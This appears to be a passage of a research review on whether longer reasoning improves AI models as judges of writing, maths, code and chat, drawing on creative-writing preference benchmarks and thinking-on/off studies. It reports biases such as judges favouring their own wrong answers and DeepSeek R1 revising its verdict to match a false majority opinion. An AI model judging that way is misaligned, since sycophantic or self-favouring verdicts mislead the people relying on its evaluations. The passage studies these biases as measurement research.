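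A long chain of thought may also consist of many short lines of thought. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites a study of "underthinking", in which models abandon promising approaches too early. The models used 225% more tokens and switched approach 418% more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Similarly, an AI judge that lists twenty considerations about a story may not have thought much about any of them.

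Training can change how longer reasoning affects a model's accuracy. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), researchers rewarded a model that answers questions about sound for the quality of its reasoning as well as for its answers. The untrained model's accuracy had collapsed with longer reasoning, but the trained model's rose to a peak of about 77%, at only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

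### Newer models, social reasoning and common sense

No one seems to have published a rerun of Gema and colleagues' tasks on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest study, *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), added irrelevant documents, old chats or misleading passages to questions from 11 existing datasets. The misleading passages lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. When distractors were present, accuracy also fell as models used more reasoning tokens. But these models also date from 2025, and they may have reasoned for longer because they were confused.

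Some newer open models still gain little from thinking on simple tasks with letters and words, such as recognizing palindromes. In *SyntaxBench* (October 2026), Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking turned off when the prompt contained one example. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way.

Results on common sense are mixed. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker meant when the literal meaning was misleading. It made them worse at some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where their first answer was sometimes right. Readers of fiction need to recognize what characters mean but don't say, so longer thinking might help an AI judge understand a story, even if it doesn't help the judge decide how good the story is.

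*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* tested models on reasoning about other people's minds. The models tended to fail when they reasoned at length and did best with moderate reasoning. Limiting the number of thinking tokens helped. The models also often worked backwards from the answer options, looking for a way to justify one of them. Making them reason first and only then match their conclusion to an option reduced this problem. An AI judge choosing between two stories could similarly describe each story's merits before comparing them, but this experiment did not test judgments of merit.

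### When the right answer is surprising

If models mostly use reasoning to defend their first impression, reasoning should help least when that impression is wrong. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested this with 40 published findings about the effects of policies. Some were obvious (giving more people health insurance increases their use of health care), and others were counter-intuitive (fining parents for collecting children late from daycare made more of them late). GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each answered questions about every case ten times with each of five prompts.

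On the harder questions, which asked whether an outcome rose, fell or didn't change, chain of thought raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points for obvious findings and by 13.8 points, from 70% to 83.8%, for counter-intuitive ones. The second gain was about half as large, but the reasoning still corrected more mistakes than it introduced. Across all the prompts, a majority vote over ten attempts raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 71.9%, because models tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

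This comparison uses only 13 obvious findings and 8 counter-intuitive ones. He decided which were which, and three people who checked the labels agreed only moderately. Before reasoning, the models scored 70% on the counter-intuitive findings, close to their 72% on all the harder questions. They should have done much worse on the counter-intuitive findings if intuition had been misleading them. GPT-5.2 got 94.5% of the counter-intuitive cases right across all five prompts, so the difficulty may not last. These are again questions of fact, some of them disputed, such as whether laws allowing people to carry concealed guns increase violent crime.

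### Tasks on which thinking harms people

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) compared AI models' direct answers with their chain-of-thought answers on six tasks. The tasks were adapted from ones that people do worse at when they put their thoughts into words.

| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, chain of thought | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chain of thought |
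|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing "words" from an artificial grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Recognizing a face | 64.0% | 51.2% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Learning labels with exceptions (rounds needed) | 2.9 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Spotting a contradiction (one of three datasets) | 53.2% | 93.9% | 65.2% | 67.5% |
| Judging water levels in tilted cups | 38% | 40% | 42% | 38% |
| Choosing an apartment, close contest | 47% | 45% | 50% | 62% |
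| Choosing an apartment, clear winner | 80% | 87% | 81% | 95% |

Chain of thought did the most harm on the first three tasks. In the third, models had to learn to sort ten vehicles into two groups. One feature predicted the group for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. GPT-4o with chain of thought stopped improving at about eight out of ten. It seems to have kept reasoning about the general rule instead of remembering the plates, even though earlier rounds had shown the plates with the right answers. As with the students' sleep, it relied on a plausible generalization instead of better evidence. Telling it firmly to match the plates solved the problem.

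Whether a model benefits from relying less on learned associations depends on what those associations are. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) follows up the grammar result. If a model's social biases partly reflect statistical associations in its training data, the reasoning that makes it worse at grammars might also make it less biased. As the title indicates, reasoning reduced measured bias, but only selectively.

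Liu and colleagues looked for tasks on which reasoning might fail, so three large failures out of six don't indicate how common such failures are. The models they tested are also from 2024. They suggest that models differ from people in ways that matter for the other three tasks: models can apply formal logic, have no experience of tilting cups, and can keep a long description in context while they work.

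Choosing an apartment is the task closest to evaluation. The models read about 80 features of each apartment. Chain of thought mostly helped, except in a Llama model that often failed to give an answer after reasoning. The more capable models weighted each feature and added up the results, so part of the gain probably came from better arithmetic. The models had to decide for themselves how much each feature mattered, but the "best" apartment was the one that scored highest when GPT-4o rated how each feature would affect an average tenant. A tenant who cares mainly about a quiet street could reasonably choose a different one.

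## Two benchmarks of creative writing that seem to disagree

Most of the tasks on which longer reasoning made models worse had answers that someone could count, measure or define in advance. LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench test judgments of writing, which have no such answers. Each benchmark gives an AI model two texts and checks whether it picks the one people preferred, so guessing scores 50%. Their best-known results seem to conflict. On LitBench, models trained to give reasons before choosing did worse than models that simply chose, but on WritingPreferenceBench, a model that reasons first had by far the highest score.

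### How each benchmark decides which text is better

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts an idea for a story and others write it. In each pair of stories, the one with more upvotes counts as the better one. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story was newer. The loser could have at most three-quarters of the winner's upvotes, and every story needed at least ten. The researchers also dropped pairs until winners were longer than losers about as often as they were shorter. This left 2,480 pairs for testing, all posted since the start of 2023, and 43,827 older pairs for training.

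These rules made a difference. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times got no higher than 65%. Another, trained on about a million pairs that weren't balanced for length, reached only 70% and mostly chose the longer story.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) describe WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark they first published in 2025. Twenty AI models wrote all of its texts, each answering every request five times. The requests span 51 categories, which include product manuals and meeting minutes as well as poetry and science fiction. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual mistakes or ignoring the request. Trained annotators then scored texts from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative enough to publish, 2 competent but predictable, 1 formulaic, and 0 fundamentally flawed or off topic. A pair of texts entered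 the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. The benchmark contains 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

Removing factual and grammatical faults makes this a better test of evaluative error than most, because a judge can't do well just by spotting mistakes. The researchers also checked for large differences in length, but the preferred English texts still vary in length about three times as much as the rejected ones.

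### Learning to give someone else's reasons

Fein and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model on the same Reddit pairs. One kind, the direct scorer, reads one story at a time and gives it a number. Its training minimizes −log σ(*w* − *l*), where *w* and *l* are its scores for the winner and the loser, and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the gap between them into the probability that the winner is the preferred story. A two-point lead, for example, corresponds to a probability of 88%, and training pushes that probability up.

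Other models read both stories and wrote only "A" or "B". The best of these and the best direct scorer both agreed with Reddit's voters on 78% of pairs. Models that wrote out their reasons before giving the letter reached 72%, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge.

Of all the comparisons in the two benchmarks, this one comes closest to isolating reasoning, since the models learned from the same pairs with and without reasons. But GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons, and the smaller models learned to imitate them. As an untrained judge, GPT-4.1 agreed with the voters on only 70.2% of the test pairs. A model that learns to argue like GPT-4.1 may also learn to judge like it, which would explain why 72% is so close to GPT-4.1's own score. Imitation also gives the model little practice at judging, because when a long explanation ends in a single-letter verdict, nearly all the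 text it learns to produce is GPT-4.1's prose.

The models that gave reasons improved with size, up to 74%, while those that wrote only a letter hardly improved. All the models were small by current standards, so a much larger one might close the gap. The result resembles the jam tasting, except that the students there came up with their own reasons.

The results from LitBench's untrained judges are weaker evidence about reasoning, because Fein and colleagues told all of these judges to explain their choice before making it. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 71%, and DeepSeek V3, a related model without training in long reasoning, scored 70%. A one-point difference on 2,480 pairs could easily be chance. The judges were right about 15 percentage points more often when their explanations discussed plot, while most other topics made little difference. Discussing plot may have helped, or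 judges may have discussed it mainly when one story's plot was obviously better.

### The model that scored 81.8%

On WritingPreferenceBench, four direct scorers averaged 52.7% across the two languages, and 14 general-purpose AI judges averaged 53.9%. Ying and colleagues contrast these with "generative reward models", which reason before judging, and suggest that modelling taste may require reasoning as an intermediate step. According to the paper's summary, these models reach 81.8%, but the detailed results show that this is one model's score in one language.

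| Reward model | Reasons first? | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

Apart from RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, the models that reason before judging score between 50% and 63%. In English, RM-Mistral-7B, which scores directly without reasoning first, does as well as the better of them.

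All three RM-R1 models reason before judging, and two of them are the same size. One of those two started from Qwen2.5, and the other from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning traces. If the table is right, the one with more training in long reasoning scored 25 points lower in English. Reasoning can't explain that gap, because both models do it. The starting model and its earlier training are more likely causes.

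The table may be wrong, though. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports 59.8% for the same model on the same English benchmark, and 53.9% on non-fiction, where the table has 91.4%. The other 7B model gets 57.4%, close to its original 56.8%, so a general difference in method probably doesn't explain the gap. The order of the texts might explain some of it, since reversing the order changed RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 12 points on one other test, though by less than 8 on five more. The discussion in *Beyond Correctness* also gives the top bilingual reward model's accuracy as 62.5%, which contradicts the paper's own table but would fit the lower score.

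The conflict between the benchmarks largely disappears if 59.8% is correct, because then no model that reasons first stands out from the best direct scorer. If the correct figure is 81.8%, one model achieved a remarkable result that the model most closely related to it could not match.

The rerun also covered models that its authors trained. The best of them, which lists criteria for the request and then checks both texts against them, scored 63.2%. On 1,200 pairs, that is indistinguishable from RM-Mistral-7B's 62.6%. RRM-7B, another reward model that reasons first, scored 44.7%. On a question from a different benchmark, about whether a thumb war is violent, RRM-7B's reasoning became confused and ended without a verdict. Such failures could push a score below 50% if they count as wrong answers.

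The original table also has nearly identical English results for two direct scorers. AceMath-7B, which its developer built for mathematics, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a general scorer almost four times its size, have the same English average and the same score in seven of eight genres. In the eighth, they score 48.0% and 49.0%. Their Chinese scores are quite different. One of the English rows is probably a copying error. Leaving out AceMath's would raise the direct scorers' overall average only from 52.7% to 53.5%, so it doesn't affect the comparison much, but it is another reason to be cautious about surprising numbers in the table.

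### General-purpose judges

Among the 14 general-purpose judges, Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy (*r* = 0.08). Doubao 1.5 Pro, a model without extended reasoning, was the most accurate in English, at 68.7%. Claude Opus 4 scored 61.0% with thinking on, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% at high effort.

This is weaker evidence against reasoning than it seems. With only 14 judges, a correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. Ying and colleagues also list DeepSeek R1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the standard models, although all three reason before answering. And the judges come from different companies and were trained differently, so any effect of reasoning can't be separated from the effects of their other differences.

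Newer judges have not done much better. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested several on a sample of WritingPreferenceBench, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, Kimi-K2.6 55.9% and GLM-5.1 59.1%. The highest score without added criteria came from the older Qwen3-32B, which scored 63.9% with reasoning on and 61.6% with it off.

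Showing each pair in both orders separates inconsistency from poor taste. GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 46% of pairs, choosing the text in the same position both times. Any judge that does this scores 50% on those pairs, regardless of its taste. Ignoring ties, GPT-5.2 must have been right on about 55% of the remaining pairs. Kimi-K2.6 was much more consistent, contradicting itself on only 11% of pairs, but it was hardly more accurate on the rest, at about 57%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on 62% of pairs but was right on about 72% of the others, perhaps because those were the easy ones.

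### What upvotes measure

The number of upvotes a story received is a fact about Reddit, so a judge can predict it without sharing the voters' taste, as with the advertisements in McMackin and Slovic's experiment. In some of the instructions they tried, Fein and colleagues asked their untrained judges which story would get more upvotes, and a wrong answer to that question is a factual error about readers.

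Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to see what the voters liked. Winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke. In one, a tyrannical queen defeats her opponents with absurd politeness. Losing stories were often dry or hard to follow, like a science-fiction story with too many characters and a constantly shifting point of view, but they didn't typically have grammatical errors. These preferences are reasonable for people browsing a forum, but a quiet story whose ending seems inevitable only on reflection might do badly there. Fein and colleagues also note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated, and that people upvote partly for social reasons.

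They tested whether the voters' taste carried over to other readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote new stories from 40 of the prompts, and the best direct scorer ranked them. Then 46 people in the United States and Britain compared the top- and bottom-ranked stories for each prompt, choosing the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The scorer had therefore learned preferences that other readers partly shared, but 57% is modest for a comparison between its highest- and lowest-ranked stories.

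### What annotators measure

The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench are closer to Hume's critics. They had to show that they could criticize creative texts and complete eight hours of training, in which they scored 50 practice examples and discussed their disagreements. This probably made their scores more consistent, partly by teaching them a single scale that ranks originality above competence. That ranking makes sense for poems, but people who use product manuals would probably prefer a predictable one. Only four people scored the English texts, so the benchmark may also reflect their tastes.

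Expert and lay judges can reach opposite verdicts on the same writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked AI models and 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative-writing programmes, to imitate passages by 50 celebrated authors. The writers then compared each other's work with the models' without knowing which was which, and 131 college-educated lay judges made the same blind comparisons. When the models worked only from instructions and sample passages, the writers preferred the human version in 82.7% of cases, while the lay judges preferred the AI version. After the researchers trained GPT-4o on individual authors' books, the writers preferred the AI version in 62% of cases.

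The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. An AI judge that learned from one group would therefore look like a poor judge to the other, even if it detected everything the two groups noticed in the passages. More reasoning about the passages wouldn't reveal which group's preferences the AI judge was supposed to match.

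Some of the experts reconsidered their criteria for good writing when they learned that they had preferred AI writing. In interviews a few weeks later, many said they no longer trusted themselves to recognize a machine's work, and some had moved towards valuing the process and intention behind a text over its aesthetic quality. This shift may have corrected a tendency to overrate polish, or it may have let them keep ranking human writing higher even though they had preferred the AI passages.

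### How much agreement is possible

Even a perfect judge will sometimes disagree with labels that are partly noise. Suppose each annotator prefers the better of two texts 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three annotators then prefers the better text in 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78% of pairs, so a judge with perfect taste would score 78%. A fourth annotator would agree with the majority only 61% of the time, which is about what the better AI judges score on WritingPreferenceBench.

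If each annotator were right 90% of the time instead, a fourth would agree with the majority on 88% of pairs. An AI judge's score of 61% could therefore mean that it is as good as a trained person or much worse. The rule that two of three annotators must agree doesn't show which is true, because three people choosing at random between two texts would also always produce a majority. The required gap in scores makes the labels more reliable, but by an unknown amount.

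Reddit's votes are noisy too. The closest pairs in LitBench have 14 votes for the winner and 10 for the loser. If 24 votes were divided at random between two equally popular stories, the split would be at least that uneven about 54% of the time. Most pairs have wider margins, and trained models picked the winner in 78% of pairs, so the votes do follow a pattern. But some of the remaining 22% would probably have gone the other way with different readers, and reasoning could not predict those.

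### Reward models trained on stories

Several teams have trained new reward models for fiction since these benchmarks appeared. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested models on picking the best of four stories, where guessing scores 25%. The best existing model, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%. Their own direct scorer, trained on about 100,000 pairs, scored 75.0%, up from 53.5% for the Qwen model it started from.

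Xia and colleagues first taught a model to prefer human stories to AI-written ones. It scored below 30% on the test, possibly because it had learned to recognize superficial signs of human writing. They then switched to pairs of AI-written texts in which the preferred one came from a model that had seen how the human author continued the story. Even the final model favoured stories with an unusual mix of very short and very long sentences. The test is also biased, because four AI models ranked many of the stories before people checked the rankings. Xia and colleagues trained only direct scorers, so their work can't show whether reasoning helps.

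*RMGAP* (2026) found that models that judge by generating text did worse on writing tasks, while direct scorers did not. Skywork-V2-Qwen3, a direct scorer, got 67.7% on writing and 65.9% on reasoning tasks, and a generative model got 62.4% and 65.7%. One proposed explanation is that the writing samples were long and varied more in formatting and phrasing, which distracted the generative judges. But the models were also trained differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either.

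The closest thing to a controlled test is *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), by Li, Lei and colleagues at Alibaba. They used the same three Qwen2.5 models to train both direct scorers and models that reason before judging. Professional screenwriters labelled the 500 test pairs, each with two continuations of the same story.

| Size of starting model | Direct scorer | Reasons first, after imitation | Reasons first, after reinforcement |
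|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 51.8% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| 14 billion | 53.2% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| 32 billion | 54.1% | 63.1% | 68.3% |

The models that reason before giving a verdict started by imitating about 1,400 explanations from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and colleagues kept an explanation only if Gemini gave the same verdict in both orders and agreed with the screenwriters. Then, during reinforcement learning, the models wrote their own explanations and got a reward whenever the verdict was right.

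The middle column fits the suspicion about LitBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% on this test, and the models trained only to imitate it scored between 58% and 63%. Like the models trained to copy GPT-4.1's reasons, they were about as accurate as the judge they copied. The models clearly outperformed Gemini only when the training rewarded correct verdicts, and Fein and colleagues didn't train their reasoning models that way.

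The advantage over direct scorers is large, at 12.7 to 14.2 points, but reasoning may not have caused it. Li and colleagues' direct scorers were trained differently and did little better than chance, whereas Fein and colleagues' direct scorers did very well with more than 43,000 human-labelled pairs. Li and colleagues had only about 4,000 pairs from screenwriters, which they supplemented with pairs on which several AI models agreed. A direct scorer may need more human examples than a model that can already discuss stories sensibly. To measure how much the reasoning contributed, Li and colleagues would have needed a model that went through the same reinforcement learning but wrote only its choice of story. None of these 2026 projects includes such a model, and the LitBench model that writes only its choice was trained without the reinforcement learning.

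## The same AI judge with reasoning switched on and off

Some language models can answer either with a long chain of thought or without one. Researchers can have such a model judge the same texts in both modes, so that differences in size and training don't affect the comparison. In these tests, reasoning often makes the judge better, sometimes by a lot. The gains are largest when the judge can work out for itself that a response is wrong.

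### Mathematics, code and chat

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with reasoning switched on and off, using three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The judges chose the better response in pairs from the JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2 collections. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and code. It helped little with factual knowledge or with safety, where the judge has to decide whether a model should have refused a request, and it sometimes made those judgments worse. The advantage also shrank as the models grew, because larger judges got more right without reasoning. Even the "non-reasoning" judges wrote a short explanation before their verdicts, so the study compared brief reasoning with longer reasoning.

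Zhang and colleagues read individual cases and found three patterns. The first was that reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something. In one mathematics problem, the solution depended on how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The count is eight, because seven of those numbers are multiples of 7 and 49 contributes a second 7. Without reasoning, the judge preferred a response that miscounted, because its explanation was more detailed. With reasoning, the judge did the calculation and chose the other response.

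Reasoning was unnecessary when the right choice was obvious, as when one response said that iron oxide makes Mars red and the other said copper oxide. It made judgments worse when it brought in irrelevant considerations. On a multiple-choice medical question, the judge chose the right response without reasoning, but with reasoning it chose the wrong one because it treated one option, about which tuning fork to use to test a patient's sense of vibration, as the main question.

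*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models from the same family, Qwen3, on RewardBench, showing every pair of responses in both orders. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. A verdict counts as consistent if it stayed the same when the researchers changed something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses. The consistency figures are averages over five such changes.

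| Type of pair | Correct, thinking off | Correct, thinking on | Consistent, thinking off | Consistent, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 80.2% | 85.0% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.1% | 95.3% |

Ordinary chat left this model little room for improvement. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had more, and thinking raised its accuracy on chat from 64% to 83%. Accuracy on hard chat improved almost as much as on mathematics and code, but most of the hard chat pairs come from LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can pick the response that follows the instructions. The better-looking response often ignores them, and a judge can notice this by rereading the instructions.

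Jayarao and colleagues also tracked how thinking changed the verdicts on individual pairs. On mathematics and code, it corrected about 90% of the verdicts that were wrong without it and made about 2% of the right ones wrong. On hard chat, the figures were 57% and 7%. Most of these corrections were not just luck on a second attempt, because combining three verdicts reached without thinking raised accuracy by less than two points on every type of pair. Most of the errors therefore seem to have been bias rather than noise.

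On safety, the 4-billion-parameter judge got 95% right with a list of criteria and no thinking, and 88% with thinking alone. A list can specify which refusals the benchmark counts as right, which a judge can't learn by reasoning for longer.

Reasoning uses several times as many tokens as judging without it, so Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to switch it on only where it was likely to help. With a pair of Llama-based judges, this approach got 80.4% of judgments right and used about 2.5 times as many tokens as never reasoning. Always reasoning got 79.9% right and used about four times as many. Letting the judge decide when to reason didn't help, because it turned reasoning on almost every time.

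### Irrelevant influences on a verdict

Consistency tests, which need no answer key, can also reveal corrections. Jayarao and colleagues tried five changes: swapping the order of the responses, telling the judge that 90% of people preferred one response, naming a response's author, giving the author's social group, and adding that the author volunteered at an animal shelter. In a sixth test, they made the worse response wordier. Across all six, the judge's verdicts were consistent about 91% of the time with thinking and 85% without.

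Most of that improvement came from mathematics and code, where consistency rose by 13 points in the five tests that covered every type of pair. On ordinary chat, where consistency was already high, it rose by 0.2 points. A judge has a good reason to ignore what 90% of people supposedly think when it has found a mistake in a calculation, but not when it merely prefers one of two acceptable responses.

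*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a similar division with other models. The researchers added a false statement that most people favoured the wrong response. Reasoning models resisted this better than ordinary models on factual questions, but were about as easily swayed on pairs labelled by human preference. The researchers describe reasoning traces in which DeepSeek R1 made its own assessment, noted that it conflicted with the majority opinion, and then revised it to agree. This looks like rationalization, although only an experiment that altered the traces could confirm it.

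Strong models may not always need to write an explanation to judge consistently. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation that judges normally wrote before a verdict. Most judges became less consistent on easy pairs. On hard pairs, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed about the same or improved slightly.

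Thinking can also make moral judgments more consistent. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) had five frontier models judge moral scenarios with thinking on and off. Thinking made three of them more consistent in how they judged people from different demographic groups, and made none less consistent. If the group is morally irrelevant, this corrects an error of judgment, though a model can be consistent and still judge every group unfairly. Average thinking length ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

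### A judge's preference for its own answers

Models tend to prefer their own work when they judge it against other models' work. This is only a bias if the work isn't better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two possibilities by using tasks with checkable answers. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong and another model's was right, and counted how often the judge still preferred its own. These are the averages for five judges:

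| Task | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Programming | 52% | 32% | 11% |
| Factual questions | 66% | 54% | 49% |

The first two columns cover the same models, and short reasoning reduced the bias in all 15 combinations of judge and task. The last column is less reliable evidence because it comes from versions that DeepSeek had retrained on reasoning traces, and the answers they wrote and then judged were different too. Some of the decline may come from judges calling a tie, which didn't count as preferring their own answer, but a judge that stops choosing its own wrong answer has still corrected a mistake.

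The smaller decline on factual questions fits what Zhang and colleagues found about knowledge. Longer thinking lets a model redo a calculation, but a model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will probably still give that date.

Chen and colleagues argue that their findings should extend to subjective tasks, partly because even a persuasive essay contains facts and logic that a judge can check. That is a good reason to expect fewer factual errors, but a judge could check two stories for mistakes and still favour the one closer to its own style.

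### Agreement with human raters

*DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models' scores for translations and news summaries matched people's scores. It compared five reasoning models with their closest non-reasoning counterparts. These comparisons are looser than switching one model's reasoning on and off, and pairing o3-mini with GPT-4o-mini was a guess.

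DeepSeek R1 mostly agreed less with human scores than DeepSeek V3, the model it was built from. For English-to-German translations, R1's correlation with human scores was 0.36, compared with 0.49 for V3. For the relevance of summaries, it was 0.30, compared with 0.45 for V3. R1 did much better than V3 at judging whether a summary was consistent with the facts in its article, with a correlation of 0.57 compared with 0.33.

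Factual consistency is the easiest of these qualities to check, but only R1 and one of the other four reasoning models judged it better than their non-reasoning counterparts. o3-mini did far worse, at 0.24 to GPT-4o-mini's 0.43. These mixed results make R1's gain less convincing as evidence that reasoning helps with checkable judgments.

Changing o3-mini's reasoning effort gives a fairer test because the model stays the same. From low to high effort, its correlation with human scores rose from 0.47 to 0.58 for English-to-German translations and from 0.49 to 0.57 for Chinese-to-English ones. The correlation barely changed for Hebrew-to-English translations or for summaries, including their factual consistency. The two gains may come from comparing the translation with the original phrase by phrase, but that wouldn't explain why summaries didn't improve, since a judge can also compare a summary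 with its article.

In one of its reasoning traces, R1 correctly identified two minor problems with a translation's wording and structure but clearly overestimated how serious they were.

Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on four yes-or-no tasks from Netflix, labelled by human annotators, in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*. The judges applied company guidelines on whether queries and responses were sensitive and whether responses were good enough. When an unnamed frontier model had to reason step by step first, it did slightly worse on three tasks and slightly better on the fourth, with no change larger than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among small open models, Mistral-7B improved on all four tasks and Qwen2.5-7B on two.

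Voting widened the gap on one task, deciding whether a response was sensitive. Taking the majority of eight verdicts raised the frontier model's score from 0.62 to 0.69 without reasoning, but lowered it from 0.62 to 0.57 with reasoning. Reasoning may have made the model lean toward the wrong verdict on more responses, and voting would then have strengthened those leanings, as in the two-essay example.

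Dong and colleagues suspect that models apply habits learned from mathematics to questions that call for a different kind of reasoning. They had the frontier model reason as each of 1,500 fictional characters, and its score on one task ranged from 0.42 to 0.79 across them. Picking the best character after seeing the scores exaggerates what anyone could gain in practice. But the range is far wider than the difference between reasoning and not reasoning, so the outlook a judge reasons from may matter more than whether it reasons.

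### Reconstructing the reasons behind human ratings

People who rate texts for research seldom record their reasons. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to infer them. They had a reasoning model rate each text 16 times and kept the first chain of thought that ended in the rating people had given. They then trained a smaller model on these chains.

Training the smaller model on chains of thought that human ratings had helped to select raised its average correlation with human ratings from 0.20 to 0.28 across eight kinds of rating. Training it on the ratings alone left the correlation at 0.19, so the written reasons mattered. The smaller model already reasoned before this training, so the improvement came from learning the selected chains of thought, not simply from thinking for longer.

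For short stories, the effect of reasoning varied with the quality being rated. The correlation between the model's ratings and people's rose from 0.18 to 0.46 for complexity, which depends partly on things a reader can list, such as characters and plot lines. It fell from 0.28 to 0.05 for engagement, although the model's ratings came closer to people's on average. Engagement is probably the closest of the eight qualities to a pure judgment of taste.

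The researchers also used the chains to write more detailed rating guidelines, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. The models' average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.36, and their correlation for engagement rose from 0.30 to 0.38. More detailed guidelines can therefore bring a model's judgments of taste closer to readers' opinions, even where training on the same chains failed.

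In another version, a model saw the human rating and then wrote an explanation for it. Guidelines based on these explanations also improved agreement on all three tasks, though usually by less. The explanations can't have caused the ratings, but they still contained usable criteria, much as people can learn something true from Cushman's "useful fictions".

### How far checkability explains the results

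The table sorts the comparisons of more and less reasoning by what makes a verdict right.

| Basis of the labels | What the judge assessed | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | Mathematics and code (Zhang and colleagues, Jayarao and colleagues) | Large gains |
| Checkable answers | Its own wrong answers (Chen and colleagues) | Less bias, with the smallest change on factual questions |
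| Checkable answers | Factual knowledge (Zhang and colleagues) | Little gain, sometimes a loss |
| Instructions or guidelines | Hard chat (Jayarao and colleagues) | Large gains, except in the smallest model |
| Instructions or guidelines | Safety (Zhang and colleagues, Jayarao and colleagues) | Little gain, sometimes a loss |
| Instructions or guidelines | Netflix queries and responses (Dong and colleagues) | Mostly slight losses in the frontier model, mixed in small ones |
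| Human ratings of partly checkable qualities | Translations and the factual consistency of summaries (Larionov and colleagues) | Mixed |
| Human preference | Ordinary chat (Jayarao and colleagues) | Little gain, except in smaller models |
| Human preference | Coherence, relevance and fluency of summaries (Larionov and colleagues) | Worse in 10 of 15 comparisons |

Checkable labels explain much of the pattern, but factual knowledge is an exception. A better predictor is whether the judge can work out the answer from the material it is given, as it can when checking a calculation or spotting an ignored instruction.

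Judgments of other kinds of work mostly fit this pattern too. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested judges that read both images and text, including one model with its thinking switched on and off. Thinking helped more with judging verifiable reasoning than open-ended responses, although small judges improved at both. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), judges assessed AI agents that operate computers. More effort usually helped, but it made two models worse at judging whether a step's goal was feasible, which the researchers consider one of the more subjective questions.

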